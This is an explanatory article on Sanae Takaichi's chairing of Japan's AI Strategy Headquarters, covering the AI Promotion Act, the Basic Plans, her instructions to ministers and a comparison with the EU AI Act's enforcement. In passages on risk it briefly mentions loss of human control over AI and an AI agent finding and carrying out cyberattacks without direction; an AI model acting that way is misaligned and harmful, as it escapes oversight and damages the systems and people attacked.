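# Sanae Takaichi as chair of Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters

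## The AI Promotion Act and the headquarters it created

Sanae Takaichi became Prime Minister of Japan in October 2025, which made her chair of the AI Strategy Headquarters (人工知能戦略本部). The Headquarters consists of all cabinet ministers. It drafts the AI Basic Plan, the government's national programme for artificial intelligence, and coordinates the ministries that carry it out. The Headquarters was then about seven weeks old, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, had provided for it in the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies (Act No. 53 of 2025, the "AI Promotion Act"). Most of the Act concerns the state's own work: supporting research, sharing computing facilities, training people, using AI in government offices and publishing the Basic Plan.

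### Why Japan passed the Act

The Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), which includes a one-page summary of the Act, says the law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and because many citizens felt anxious about it. Criminal law and the statutes for individual industries already covered some of the possible harms, but the document says Japan needed a further law to encourage innovation and deal with risk at the same time.

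Japan lagged in both using AI and investing in it. According to The Japan Times, the outline of the first Basic Plan, which ministers discussed in September 2025, described AI investment as minimal for an economy of Japan's size. *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides, connects this with older problems. Real wages rose about 3 per cent in thirty years while American wages rose about 50 per cent, domestic business investment stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen, and the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by roughly a fifth. The slides present AI as a way to help with all three, but this benefit is a projection, and the figure given for it, an average saving of 17.2 per cent in working hours, covers robots and self-driving vehicles as well as AI.

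On 2 June 2025, Minoru Kiuchi, then the science minister, listed deepfakes, prejudice and discrimination, all sources of public anxiety, among the main topics of the Diet debate. His remarks are in the minutes of the AI Strategy Council (ＡＩ戦略会議, 2025), a group of experts that advised the government before the Act. Kiuchi also said that officials had already begun preliminary inquiries into AI in recruitment and into sexual deepfakes, without waiting for the new body, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025).

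The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June, and most of it took effect that day. The chapters on the Basic Plan and the Headquarters took effect on 1 September, so official accounts give that as the date of full effect.

The Act has 28 articles in four chapters. The first sets out principles and general duties, including companies' duty to cooperate with government measures. The second lists what the state must do, including supporting research, preparing guidelines and investigating harm. The third is a single article on the Basic Plan, and the fourth sets up the Headquarters. A supplementary clause requires the government to review how the Act is working and to act on the result if it sees a need, but sets no date.

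### Who sits on the Headquarters and what the chair may do

The government's English version of the law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), sets out who belongs to the headquarters. The Prime Minister chairs it. The Chief Cabinet Secretary, who is the government's chief spokesman and coordinator, and the Minister for AI Strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member.

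Under Article 20, the Headquarters drafts the Basic Plan and promotes its implementation. It also plans other important AI measures and coordinates the ministries. Under Article 25, it can request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask anyone else for cooperation when it sees a particular need. The Act sets no penalty for refusing these requests.

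The Act describes the chair's powers only briefly. She manages the affairs of the Headquarters as a whole and directs and supervises its personnel. She also submits the draft plan to the Cabinet for a decision and then publishes it, though Article 18 assigns both tasks to the Prime Minister without mentioning the chair. The Act does not let the chair overrule a minister, move money between budgets or give orders to companies.

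A Japanese Prime Minister could already direct ministers on AI policy before the AI Promotion Act. The Constitution lets the Prime Minister appoint and dismiss ministers and, together with the Cabinet Act, supervise the ministries in line with policy agreed by the Cabinet. Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor, used only these powers at the AI Strategy Council on 2 June 2025, two days before the Act was promulgated. Ishiba told ministers to produce a basic plan and guidelines by winter, and asked that the plan cover physical AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. Three months later, as chair of the new Headquarters, Ishiba gave similar instructions. The minutes of that meeting and of Takaichi's meeting in December 2025 attribute the closing instructions to the Prime Minister and do not use the title of chair.

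So her instructions to ministers rest on her ordinary powers as Prime Minister, not on a special power under the Act. The Act mainly adds permanence. If a later Prime Minister lost interest in AI, the government would still have a legal duty to keep a Basic Plan and a standing office to write it. The plan also supports the Prime Minister's ordinary powers, because once the Cabinet has adopted it, it is agreed policy, which is the basis on which a Prime Minister supervises the ministries.

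The AI minister handles the work between meetings. Kiuchi was the first AI minister, serving under Ishiba. Kimi Onoda holds the post under Takaichi, along with economic security and several other portfolios. The minister presents the agenda to the Headquarters and chairs an inter-ministry council of about forty senior officials. The Headquarters created this council at its first meeting through its decision *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025).

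The secretariat is in the Cabinet Office, as Article 26 requires. The AI Policy Promotion Office, which does the drafting, is small for its task. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, a member of the expert panel that advises the Headquarters, said in June 2026 that a select few were handling everything from relations with the European Union to ratification of an international treaty on AI. She and the panel's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, both asked for more staff.

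The Act does not mention the expert panel. Sixteen members attended its first session on 19 September 2025, according to the panel's minutes (人工知能戦略専門調査会, 2025). Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, leads the panel. Its members include academics, commercial lawyers, executives from companies such as Sony, NEC, Sakana AI and Sakura Internet, and the head of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that evaluates AI models. Several members work for firms that build or sell AI and could gain from a plan to promote it.

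### The meetings

| Meeting | Date and time | Chair | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 September 2025, 10:15–10:35 | Ishiba | Adopted operating rules; began work on the first Basic Plan |
| Second | Between late October and 19 December 2025 | Takaichi (inferred) | Took up a change to the inter-ministry council's membership |
| Third | 19 December 2025, 10:20–10:30 | Takaichi | Adopted the draft of the first Basic Plan and the appropriateness guidelines |
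| Fourth | June 2026 | Takaichi | Took up the first draft of the second Basic Plan |
| Fifth | 10 July 2026, 8:35–8:45 | Takaichi | Adopted the draft of the second Basic Plan; received an interim strategy on vertical AI |

Ishiba asked ministers to build the first plan around four headings: using AI, creating it, making it more reliable and working alongside it, according to the Headquarters' minutes for September 2025 (人工知能戦略本部). Both plans have kept this framework. The Prime Minister's Office's *AI Strategic Headquarters* (2025) confirms that Ishiba chaired the September meeting, and a notice of the same title (2026) confirms that Takaichi chaired the fifth.

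The paper for the second meeting, *「人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について」の一部改正について（案）*, has a blank where the date should be and names no chair. It replaces the name of a regional policy office from Ishiba's time with that of an office from Takaichi's, which places the meeting after she took over and before the third meeting in December. Ministers may have met in person or approved the paper by circulation. The paper also made a minor change by adding officials responsible for regulatory reform and for trade and economic security.

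The vertical AI strategy on the July agenda concerns AI built for a single industry or public service. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) mentions drug development and police operations among the fields. It is unclear whether the Headquarters has met again since July 2026.

### How the government made the second Basic Plan

Article 18 requires only that the Headquarters draft the plan and that the Prime Minister seek a Cabinet decision on the draft, then publish the plan without delay. The Act does not require expert groups or public comment, but the government used both for the second plan.

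Takaichi started the revision at the December 2025 meeting, four days before the Cabinet adopted the first plan. She asked Onoda to expand the plan by the following summer with investment targets, reform of rules, training and a data strategy. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper from April, puts her instruction at the top and assigns each of her four subjects to a working group of experts. It adds two more subjects, the human abilities needed in an age of AI and a stronger AISI. The five groups held about eighteen sessions between 2 February and 30 March. The full panel then spent two hours on the revision on 9 April, according to its minutes (人工知能戦略専門調査会, 2026).

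Some of what the experts said in those weeks appears in the June draft of the plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（素案）*. One participant in the group on social frameworks argued for a "perpetual beta", the idea that rules, like software, should go into use early and change constantly. The group adopted the phrase in its interim findings, and it appears in one of the draft's four principles. The same group proposed that the Headquarters gather information on risks and prompt each ministry to check its own rules, and the draft includes this proposal nearly unchanged.

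The government published the draft for comment on Friday 19 June 2026 and closed the consultation the following Tuesday, after receiving about 9,000 comments. By Friday 26 June the secretariat had revised the text for the panel, which discussed it for two hours. The minutes of that session (人工知能戦略専門調査会, 2026) record several views of the comments. Yosuke Okada, who runs the AI company ABEJA, thought most dealt with wording, gaps in understanding and practical points. Ema drew attention to concerns about human rights and the environment, and wanted the government to show that it was willing to talk with citizens. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer, suspected that AI bots had written many of the comments and called for technical countermeasures. The panel left the final wording to Matsuo. The Headquarters adopted the plan on 10 July and the Cabinet on 14 July.

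The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business association, complained that the consultation had lasted less than a week and asked for about a month. It submitted these comments, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), on the closing day. The association accepted that the government had no obligation to consult on the plan, but argued that a plan to reorganise the whole of society around AI could not work without industry, and that nobody could collect industry's views so quickly. It said it had made the same complaint about the consultation on the appropriateness guidelines, the non-binding guidance on AI development and use that the Headquarters adopted in December 2025.

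The minutes of 26 June record no answer to this complaint. Onoda thanked those who had written, said their comments were mainly about how to achieve trustworthy AI, and kept to the target of early July. The complaint seems fair to me on the dates alone. The comment period included a weekend, and the secretariat then had three days to consider some 9,000 submissions, even if bots wrote a large share of them.

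The ministers' own part was brief. The Headquarters' third meeting, in December 2025, lasted ten minutes, according to its minutes (人工知能戦略本部). Onoda explained the agenda, the ministers adopted a national plan and a set of guidelines, thirteen ministers and vice-ministers made statements, and Takaichi gave her instructions. The statements are too long to read aloud comfortably in ten minutes, so some were probably submitted in writing. The July meeting was just as short (人工知能戦略本部, 2026). Ishiba's meeting was also short, at twenty minutes. At all three meetings, ministers adopted the proposals exactly as drafted.

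The national plan must have been negotiated before those ten minutes, but the minutes do not record where. It may have happened in the expert panel, which met for two hours on 5 December, according to its minutes (人工知能戦略専門調査会, 2025), or in talks between ministries, which leave no public minutes. A short meeting is poor evidence that the chair has little influence. Takaichi's request of December 2025 supplied four of the six subjects that the working groups discussed in February and March, long before the second plan came back to her for approval.

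## What Takaichi has told the headquarters to do

Takaichi wants ministers to spread AI through Japanese society, starting with their own offices, and to develop AI reliable enough to sell abroad. She set out this programme at the Headquarters' meeting on 19 December 2025 and revised it on 10 July 2026. It is unclear whether she spoke at the June meeting.

### Her case for promoting AI

Takaichi told the Headquarters in December that "AI will dictate our national power," in the English version from Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. The government explains why in its second Basic Plan, which focuses on AI agents. These systems plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct their own mistakes. The government argues that organisations using agents can decide and act faster, so a country that uses them widely gains economic, military and technological strength.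 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi made the military part of this argument at the December meeting, calling AI an important factor in the outcome of battles.

Dependence on other countries is part of the same concern, because if ministries, the armed forces and essential infrastructure all ran on foreign AI, a foreign government or company could cut off their access. The plan therefore aims for "AI sovereignty", by which the government means being able to choose and run AI without relying too heavily on any one country or firm. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), Japan's revised national security documents will similarly call for less reliance on other countries' AI, and for Japan to become a leading AI nation behind only the United States and China.

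According to the plan, Japan's large companies and research institutes have adopted AI quickly, but up to 2025 the country fell further behind faster-growing countries in both AI use and private investment. This is why Takaichi spoke in December of a "counteroffensive".

Her argument from labour shortages fits Japan best. According to the Cabinet Office's slides, the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo is about 15 million people, and the projected saving in working hours is equivalent to about 12 million workers. When a farm or bus company cannot find anyone to hire, a machine that does the job may keep it going, whereas in a country with plenty of workers the machine may put someone out of work.

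Takaichi thinks Japan can sell reliability. The plan favours vertical and physical AI because Japanese factories, hospitals and infrastructure operators hold their own data. Vertical AI would first gather workers' experience, including skills that nobody has written down, and developers would then use that data to build physical AI. Takaichi calls the result "trustworthy AI" (*shinrai dekiru AI*) and expects Japan's reputation in the physical world to carry over to it.

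This last step is the weakest. Japanese cars and trains earned their reputation over decades in which customers could see how they performed. Good data may help make a model reliable, but a buyer would still want to see test results. The plan promises facilities for testing the performance and reliability of AI, and Takaichi has asked for a stronger AISI. If reliability is the selling point, Japan has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to test AI well.

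### The seven instructions of December 2025

Takaichi gave seven instructions at the December meeting, according to its minutes. She named a minister for three of them.

| Instruction | Minister she named | Amount or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Make full use of Gennai, the Digital Agency's generative AI system for government staff | None | Over 100,000 officials from May 2026 |
| Strengthen AISI | Onoda and Akazawa | A staff of 200, on a par with Britain |
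| Develop a domestic foundation model for physical AI | Akazawa | None |
| Develop and introduce services that solve social problems | None | Over 400 billion yen of measures already in the latest economic package |
| Hold an AI summit in Japan | None | As early as possible |
| Promote public and private investment in trustworthy AI | None | Over 1 trillion yen of public money "for the time being", with tax incentives |
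| Carry out the first Basic Plan at once and expand it | Onoda | Summer 2026 |

Ryosei Akazawa is the minister of economy, trade and industry. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Takaichi wanted this one to draw on high-quality industrial data. The services in the fourth instruction were meant to help small companies and regional economies, and then to be sold abroad.

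Responsibility was clearer than the table suggests. The Digital Minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the same meeting that the Digital Agency would extend Gennai to all ministries from the next financial year. Takaichi asked every minister to tell companies in their sector what the government had promised and to press them to invest as well.

A subcommittee of her party, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, also backed some of the ideas. In an urgent proposal dated the same day, it asked for an early AI summit in Japan and an AISI modelled on its British counterpart.

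### What came of them

Gennai passed its target. The second Basic Plan reports that 180,000 staff are involved and describes this as the largest deployment in Japan. The number measures reach, but not how often officials use the system or whether their work has become faster or better. Takaichi had asked for creative use that would show the public what trustworthy AI was for.

The government now wants to extend Gennai to regional offices, add AI agents and use more models built in Japan. It is also releasing the system as open-source software so that local governments can adopt it more easily. Government use is also meant to support Japan's AI industry, since ministries can be early customers while private demand is still growing.

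Takaichi did not say over how many years the government would spend the 1 trillion yen, or whether it included the 400 billion yen. It is also unclear how much of the total the ministries have spent. The tax incentives are further along. The second plan relies on two of them, one for productivity-raising equipment and one for research, to attract private investment.

The plan also contains much larger projections, which combine public and private money. For the period to the 2040 financial year, it assumes investment of 23.1 trillion yen in vertical AI, 10.5 trillion in physical AI and 68 trillion in the semiconductors that support them.

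On 30 June 2026 Takaichi told the Japan Growth Strategy Council that every minister should draw up multi-year spending plans for a new "strong and prosperous Japan" investment framework. When she met physical AI firms on 12 November, they also asked for several years of support for early buyers of robots, and for faster development of a domestic AI base. She told Minoru Kiuchi, now the minister for growth strategy, to set out what support the state would give and how much it would cost. Eleven months after her December instructions, the amount for physical AI was still under discussion, and companies were still waiting for the domestic technology she had asked Akazawa to develop.

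The summit has gathered support but has no announced date. Takaichi asked other countries to back it in a video message to the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France did so in April, according to the Foreign Ministry's (外務省) *AI分野の協力に関する日仏共同声明（概要）*, a summary of a joint statement on AI. In July Takaichi told Onoda to start arranging the summit with the countries concerned, and in November she still spoke of holding it "at an early date".

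### "Japan AX" in July 2026

In her July remarks, Takaichi gave the programme a new name, "Japan AX". AX is short for "AI transformation", which means that an organisation rethinks how it makes decisions and does its work on the assumption that AI is available throughout. She had mainly asked for more AI in existing work in December, but now she also wanted the work and the rules that govern it to change.

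Many of the aims carried over, including physical AI, the summit, a stronger AISI and the idea that government should go first. Vertical AI was new to her instructions. She asked Onoda to prepare strategies in three areas: industrial competitiveness, including robotics; work affected by labour shortages; and strategic fields such as defence and cybersecurity. She told Akazawa to build a domestic base for developing physical AI, support the mass production of robots and create an international centre for robotics. Takaichi gave no new spending figure and referred instead to the investment framework.

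In a speech to the regulatory reform council on 29 June, Takaichi used walking robots as an example of where rules need to change. She said current rules restrict even trials on pavements, and investors stay away as a result. The government would therefore clarify how a company gets permission to use the road and how vehicle law treats such robots. She thought this would bring in investment. The wider review is more ambitious because it covers regulations across all ministries and starts from the assumption that AI is in use.

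Takaichi also promised to bring in technical experts from outside government and to build an AI administration comparable to those of other countries. Ema and Matsuo had asked for more staff the month before. In her July remarks, she also committed to reviewing the AI Promotion Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, the official term for the most capable models.

The first follow-up to Takaichi's instructions gave priority to adoption. On 22 October, three weeks after she gave them, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara opened a new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council to act on them. By the end of the year, Kihara wanted a picture of what AX would look like in 2030, a set of principles for reform, and measures to speed up adoption. Stronger AI governance was among the subjects to settle after the new year. Kihara also asked for work on the review of the Act to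 go ahead, so the government has not dropped governance.

The Headquarters is now only one of several bodies through which Takaichi directs AI policy. The growth strategy council deals with investment, and the new council coordinates changes to the rules. Her instructions to the Headquarters are the fullest statement of what she wants, but much of the funding and legal change depends on decisions made elsewhere.

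### What she says about risk

In April 2016, as communications minister, Takaichi presented eight principles for AI development to her Group of Seven (G7) counterparts at a meeting in Shikoku. According to The Japan Times, the principles included human control over AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy. She said the other ministers had generally supported her call for further discussion.

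Takaichi (高市) returned to this episode in March 2026 in *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026), a message that a deputy minister read out for her. The audience was the group of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international norms for generative AI that Japan launched as G7 chair in 2023. She recalled the 2016 principles as an early Japanese contribution but did not mention human control, and the only risk she named was to information security.

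Her statements as Prime Minister focus mainly on security. In December 2025 she mentioned growing anxiety about AI safety and asked for every effort on AI security. In her message to the February summit, she wanted countries to minimise AI's risks, especially to information security, while sharing systems that work together. At the G7 summit in June she spoke more generally about addressing risks and building a "trustworthy" framework, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

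In July, Takaichi said high-performance AI could help solve Japan's problems and strengthen the country, but also brought new risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks. According to the second plan, an AI agent might find a weakness in a computer system, work out an attack, carry it out and correct its own errors, all without a person directing each step. The government's response includes using the same kind of AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems.

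In November 2026 she added loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. On 9 November she took part online in a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges and called international cooperation essential. Loss of control does not appear in her December or July remarks to the Headquarters. At the Headquarters' first meeting, in September 2025, before she became chair, the internal affairs minister, Seiichiro Murakami, pointed to warnings that humans might become unable to control AI.

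In the November statement, Takaichi returned to the concern behind her 2016 principle, but the statement is very brief. Jiji's report includes no explanation of how control might be lost and no measure she proposed against it, so the statement is better evidence that she recognises the risk than that she has a policy on it.

After the meeting, the French government published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, and it credits the Hiroshima AI Process with laying the groundwork. Takaichi did not sign it, according to *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on the German news site Sumikai. If this is right, it is surprising, since she had asked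 in July for the government to be able to evaluate such models itself, and her reasons are unknown. But Jiji's report does not mention the declaration, and one news article is weak evidence for a diplomatic decision.

Both her speeches to the Headquarters omit many of the other risks in the second plan, including deepfakes, the use of people's voices without permission, copyright infringement, excessive dependence on AI and uncertainty about who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. This does not prove that she thinks them unimportant, because her remarks were short and individual ministries deal with these subjects. But the risks she has raised there are mostly threats to security, while the public anxiety that helped to produce the Act was largely about harm to individuals.

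### Whether AI takes jobs

Takaichi told the companies she met on 12 November 2026 that physical AI does not take people's jobs. She said it lets people and robots work side by side, eases labour shortages, especially in the regions, and frees workers from heavy or dangerous tasks to do more creative work. She also repeated the government's 2040 targets of about 10 million AI robots in use in Japan and sales of 20 trillion yen, which would be more than 30 per cent of the world market.

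The claim is reasonable for work that employers cannot find people to do, but less certain for the economy as a whole. The infrastructure ministry, for example, wants construction sites to need at least 30 per cent fewer people by the 2040 financial year, partly by using AI. Some workers will lose their jobs unless retirements shrink the construction workforce at least as quickly. Takaichi also expects robots in shops and homes, and the shortage of workers may not be equally severe everywhere that companies find robots worth buying.

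Her government treats AI's effect on jobs as an open question. The second plan lists it among the risks of AI agents and commits ministries to study where AI replaces workers and where it complements them. The labour minister, Kenichiro Ueno, promised in December 2025 to examine the employment problems that AI might cause. Takaichi's assurance covered only physical AI, and much of the work that agents can do is in offices.

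## Japan's voluntary approach and the European Union's binding rules

Takaichi's programme depends on companies cooperating, because the AI Promotion Act contains no penalties. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets binding duties, with fines for companies that break them.

### What the Act requires of companies

Article 7 is the only article that places duties on ordinary businesses. It covers companies that develop or sell AI products and those that only use AI at work. In the English text from Japanese Law Translation, these companies are to "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures under the Act.

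Companies cannot be fined for refusing to cooperate, but lawyers differ on how strong the duty to cooperate is. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) calls the responsibilities in Article 7 non-binding. One Asia Lawyers Group, a network of law firms, notes in an August 2026 newsletter that "must cooperate" is stronger wording than "endeavor", and that a company that refuses may receive official guidance.

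The Act does not mention companies based abroad, but in April 2025 the responsible minister told the lower house that the law covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan, for instance by offering AI in Japanese. This matters because many of the most capable models come from other countries.

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. These are the appropriateness guidelines of December 2025. They set no absolute level of safety that a company must reach, and leave each organisation to decide what is suitable for its own use of AI. According to One Asia Lawyers, they recommend that companies:

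- involve senior managers in monitoring AI from design to use, and train staff;
- explain, within reason, where training data came from, and warn users about a system's limits;
- assess the risk of criminal misuse, and work on watermarks or other ways to identify AI output;
- plan how to limit damage and recover quickly after a failure;
- keep talking to the owners of data and, if their AI has a large social influence, look for ways to share profits with them.

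Two ministries also publish a more practical voluntary guide with checklists, which they updated in March 2026 to cover AI agents and physical AI.

Article 16 requires the government to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Committees of both houses of the Diet asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy demands for information when doing so.

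### What gives the guidance force

Japan does have rules for AI, because its older laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. Privacy law limits what a developer may do with personal data, criminal law covers fraud committed with AI, and someone who suffers a loss can sue for damages. In April 2026 the economy ministry published a guide to how the existing liability rules apply to AI. The guide treats AI that assists a person separately from AI that people rely on or that replaces them.

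These laws leave gaps. Copyright law covers AI, but a member of the AI Strategy Council said in June 2025 that developers, including foreign ones, were free to train models on Japanese works. The member wanted clearer rules on rights because many manga and anime creators were uneasy about AI. The government drafted a code on intellectual property under which companies would comply or explain why they do not, but had not finished it by August 2026. Privacy, copyright and criminal law also do not require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

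Publicity could pressure companies that ignore official advice. Article 16 allows "other necessary measures", and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may disclose information publicly. One Asia Lawyers cites press reports that officials have considered naming companies in some cases. A firm that sells AI to banks or hospitals would have good reason to avoid being named, but the anonymous maker of a deepfake app might not care.

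The government can also put pressure on AI companies through its purchasing. The Digital Agency issued a guideline in May 2025 on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. A ministry can write a safety requirement into a contract and enforce it as any customer could. This gives the state some influence, but only over companies that want its business.

Two members of the expert panel suggested further ways to make soft law work, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes for November 2025. Arisa Ema wanted investors to reward companies that govern AI well, as some already do for good environmental and social practice. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted the government to monitor whether companies follow the guidelines. In practice, monitoring has to come first, because investors cannot reward a company, and officials cannot name one, without knowing what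 it does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU regulates only some AI heavily. Its AI Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk and places no duties on the lowest. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, an estimate from when the Act was proposed in 2021 put 85 per cent of systems at that level. Generative AI has since become widespread, so the share may be different now.

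The top level covers banned uses, including harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to systems built for this purpose, and to systems sold without reasonable safeguards when the company could foresee that users would be able to produce such material repeatedly. Japan's Act has no list of banned uses and leaves such cases to criminal law and official guidance.

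The European Union's high-risk systems include those used in recruitment, policing and border control, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one there, a company will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Japan's guidelines recommend some of the same steps, but a company can sell the system in Japan without taking them.

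Below this level, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have rules of their own. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 calculations. According to the Commission's text of Article 53, the developer must:

- keep technical documents and provide them to the authorities on request;
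- give useful information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for obeying copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm. The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The developer of such a model must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds, according to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The developer must report serious incidents as well.

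Companies can show that they comply with these rules by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Union also uses soft law, then, but a developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities enforce most of the other rules, although amendments in 2026 gave the AI Office more enforcement duties, including for AI built into very large online platforms. Japan has no equivalent regulator, because neither the Headquarters nor AISI punishes companies.

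The highest fines, for banned uses, are 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. For most other breaches by companies, the figures are 15 million euros or 3 per cent.

### The timetable in December 2026

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans |
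| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins for these, the bans and general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on sexual deepfake and child abuse systems; generative systems already on sale must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

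These dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for sensitive uses and by 12 months for regulated products. The European Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the change took effect on 27 July.

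The law that made the change, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Keeping the old dates would have raised companies' costs too much. The law relaxed the duty to train staff in AI but also added the new bans.

### An example: a developer refuses to hand over safety documents

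Suppose a company with worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros in its last financial year releases a new general-purpose model in both Japan and the EU. Training the model took more than 10^25 calculations, so the EU presumes it poses systemic risk. The company refuses to give its safety documents to Japanese or EU authorities.

In the EU, the authorities could take these steps:

1. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This is optional.
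2. The Commission can make a formal request under Article 91. It must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
3. If the company still refuses, the Commission can begin the process of fining it. It must first share its preliminary findings and let the company respond.
4. The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. The Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can fine a company that refuses access.
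5. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Ignoring this request can also lead to a fine.

The Commission's text of Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million euros, or about 11 days of revenue. The 15 million euro figure applies only to companies with turnover below 500 million euros.

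The actual fine could be much lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The company could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. For a company with many European customers, having to withdraw the model might cost more than the fine.

In Japan, the government would have fewer options:

1. The Headquarters or a ministry can ask for the documents and point to the duty to cooperate in Article 7.
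2. If the company refuses, the government can give it guidance or advice under Article 16. The Act does not let officials fine the company, force it to hand over the documents or take the model off the market.
3. The government might make the refusal public, and ministries could stop buying the company's products.
4. AISI could test the released model as an ordinary customer would. This might reveal some dangers, but not the results of the company's own tests.
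5. If the model is involved in a breach of another law, such as privacy law, the authority responsible for that law can act. Refusing the request is not in itself such a breach.

The Act therefore imposes no fines, but companies can still cooperate voluntarily. AISI, which the government set up in 2024 while Takaichi was science and technology minister, has a cooperation agreement with the American developer Anthropic. Kimi Onoda told the expert panel that the government had welcomed the agreement when the company visited Takaichi in 2025. Such agreements may give Japan good information about a model, but the government cannot count on evaluating a model if the developer can refuse. Takaichi's promised review of the Act concerns this weakness.

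### The case for Japan's design

Japan and the European Union both think people will use AI more if they trust it. They disagree about whether the public can trust companies that don't face penalties.

One member of the AI Strategy Council argued in June 2025 that the lack of penalties was a strength. With many AI problems, it is unclear whether anyone has broken the law. Authorities with strong penalties may hesitate to use them in such cases, and companies that fear punishment may keep quiet. Without penalties, officials can ask questions earlier, and companies can be more open about what went wrong. The member thought this would help most with problems that involve several laws and have no obvious regulator.

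The same member also thought voluntary rules could keep up better with the technology. Amending Japan's privacy law takes enormous effort and can take several years from the first discussions to the new rules taking effect. The Headquarters adopted the appropriateness guidelines less than four months after the Act took full effect, and can revise them without going back to the Diet. The EU needed a new law just to change the dates in its AI Act, although the Commission can itself update the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for systemic risk.

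The investment argument is that companies will build and test more AI where the rules cost them less. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC told the expert panel that excessive regulation could hold back innovation, and that technical safeguards should come first where they can reduce a risk. Naganuma also warned that duties unique to Japan would raise costs for companies that sell worldwide. This is a good reason to follow international norms, as Article 13 requires, but it is not an argument against penalties themselves, because a binding rule that matched those of other countries might add little cost.

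The case is strongest when a company wants to behave well but does not yet know how, and much weaker when a company knows what the government wants and refuses, as in the example.

### The case for the EU's design

The main argument for binding rules is that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's goodwill. Under such rules, an authority can demand evidence from a company and punish it for refusing, and a court can check whether the authority acted fairly.

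Binding rules also treat companies equally. Under voluntary guidance, a company that skips testing and documentation saves money and may release its product sooner than a careful rival. Naganuma recognized part of this problem and suggested that Japan give companies credit for voluntary efforts as well as recording their failures. The EU requires the same work from everyone who sells the same kind of system there, including Japanese companies. Its single set of rules also replaces what might otherwise be 27 national ones.

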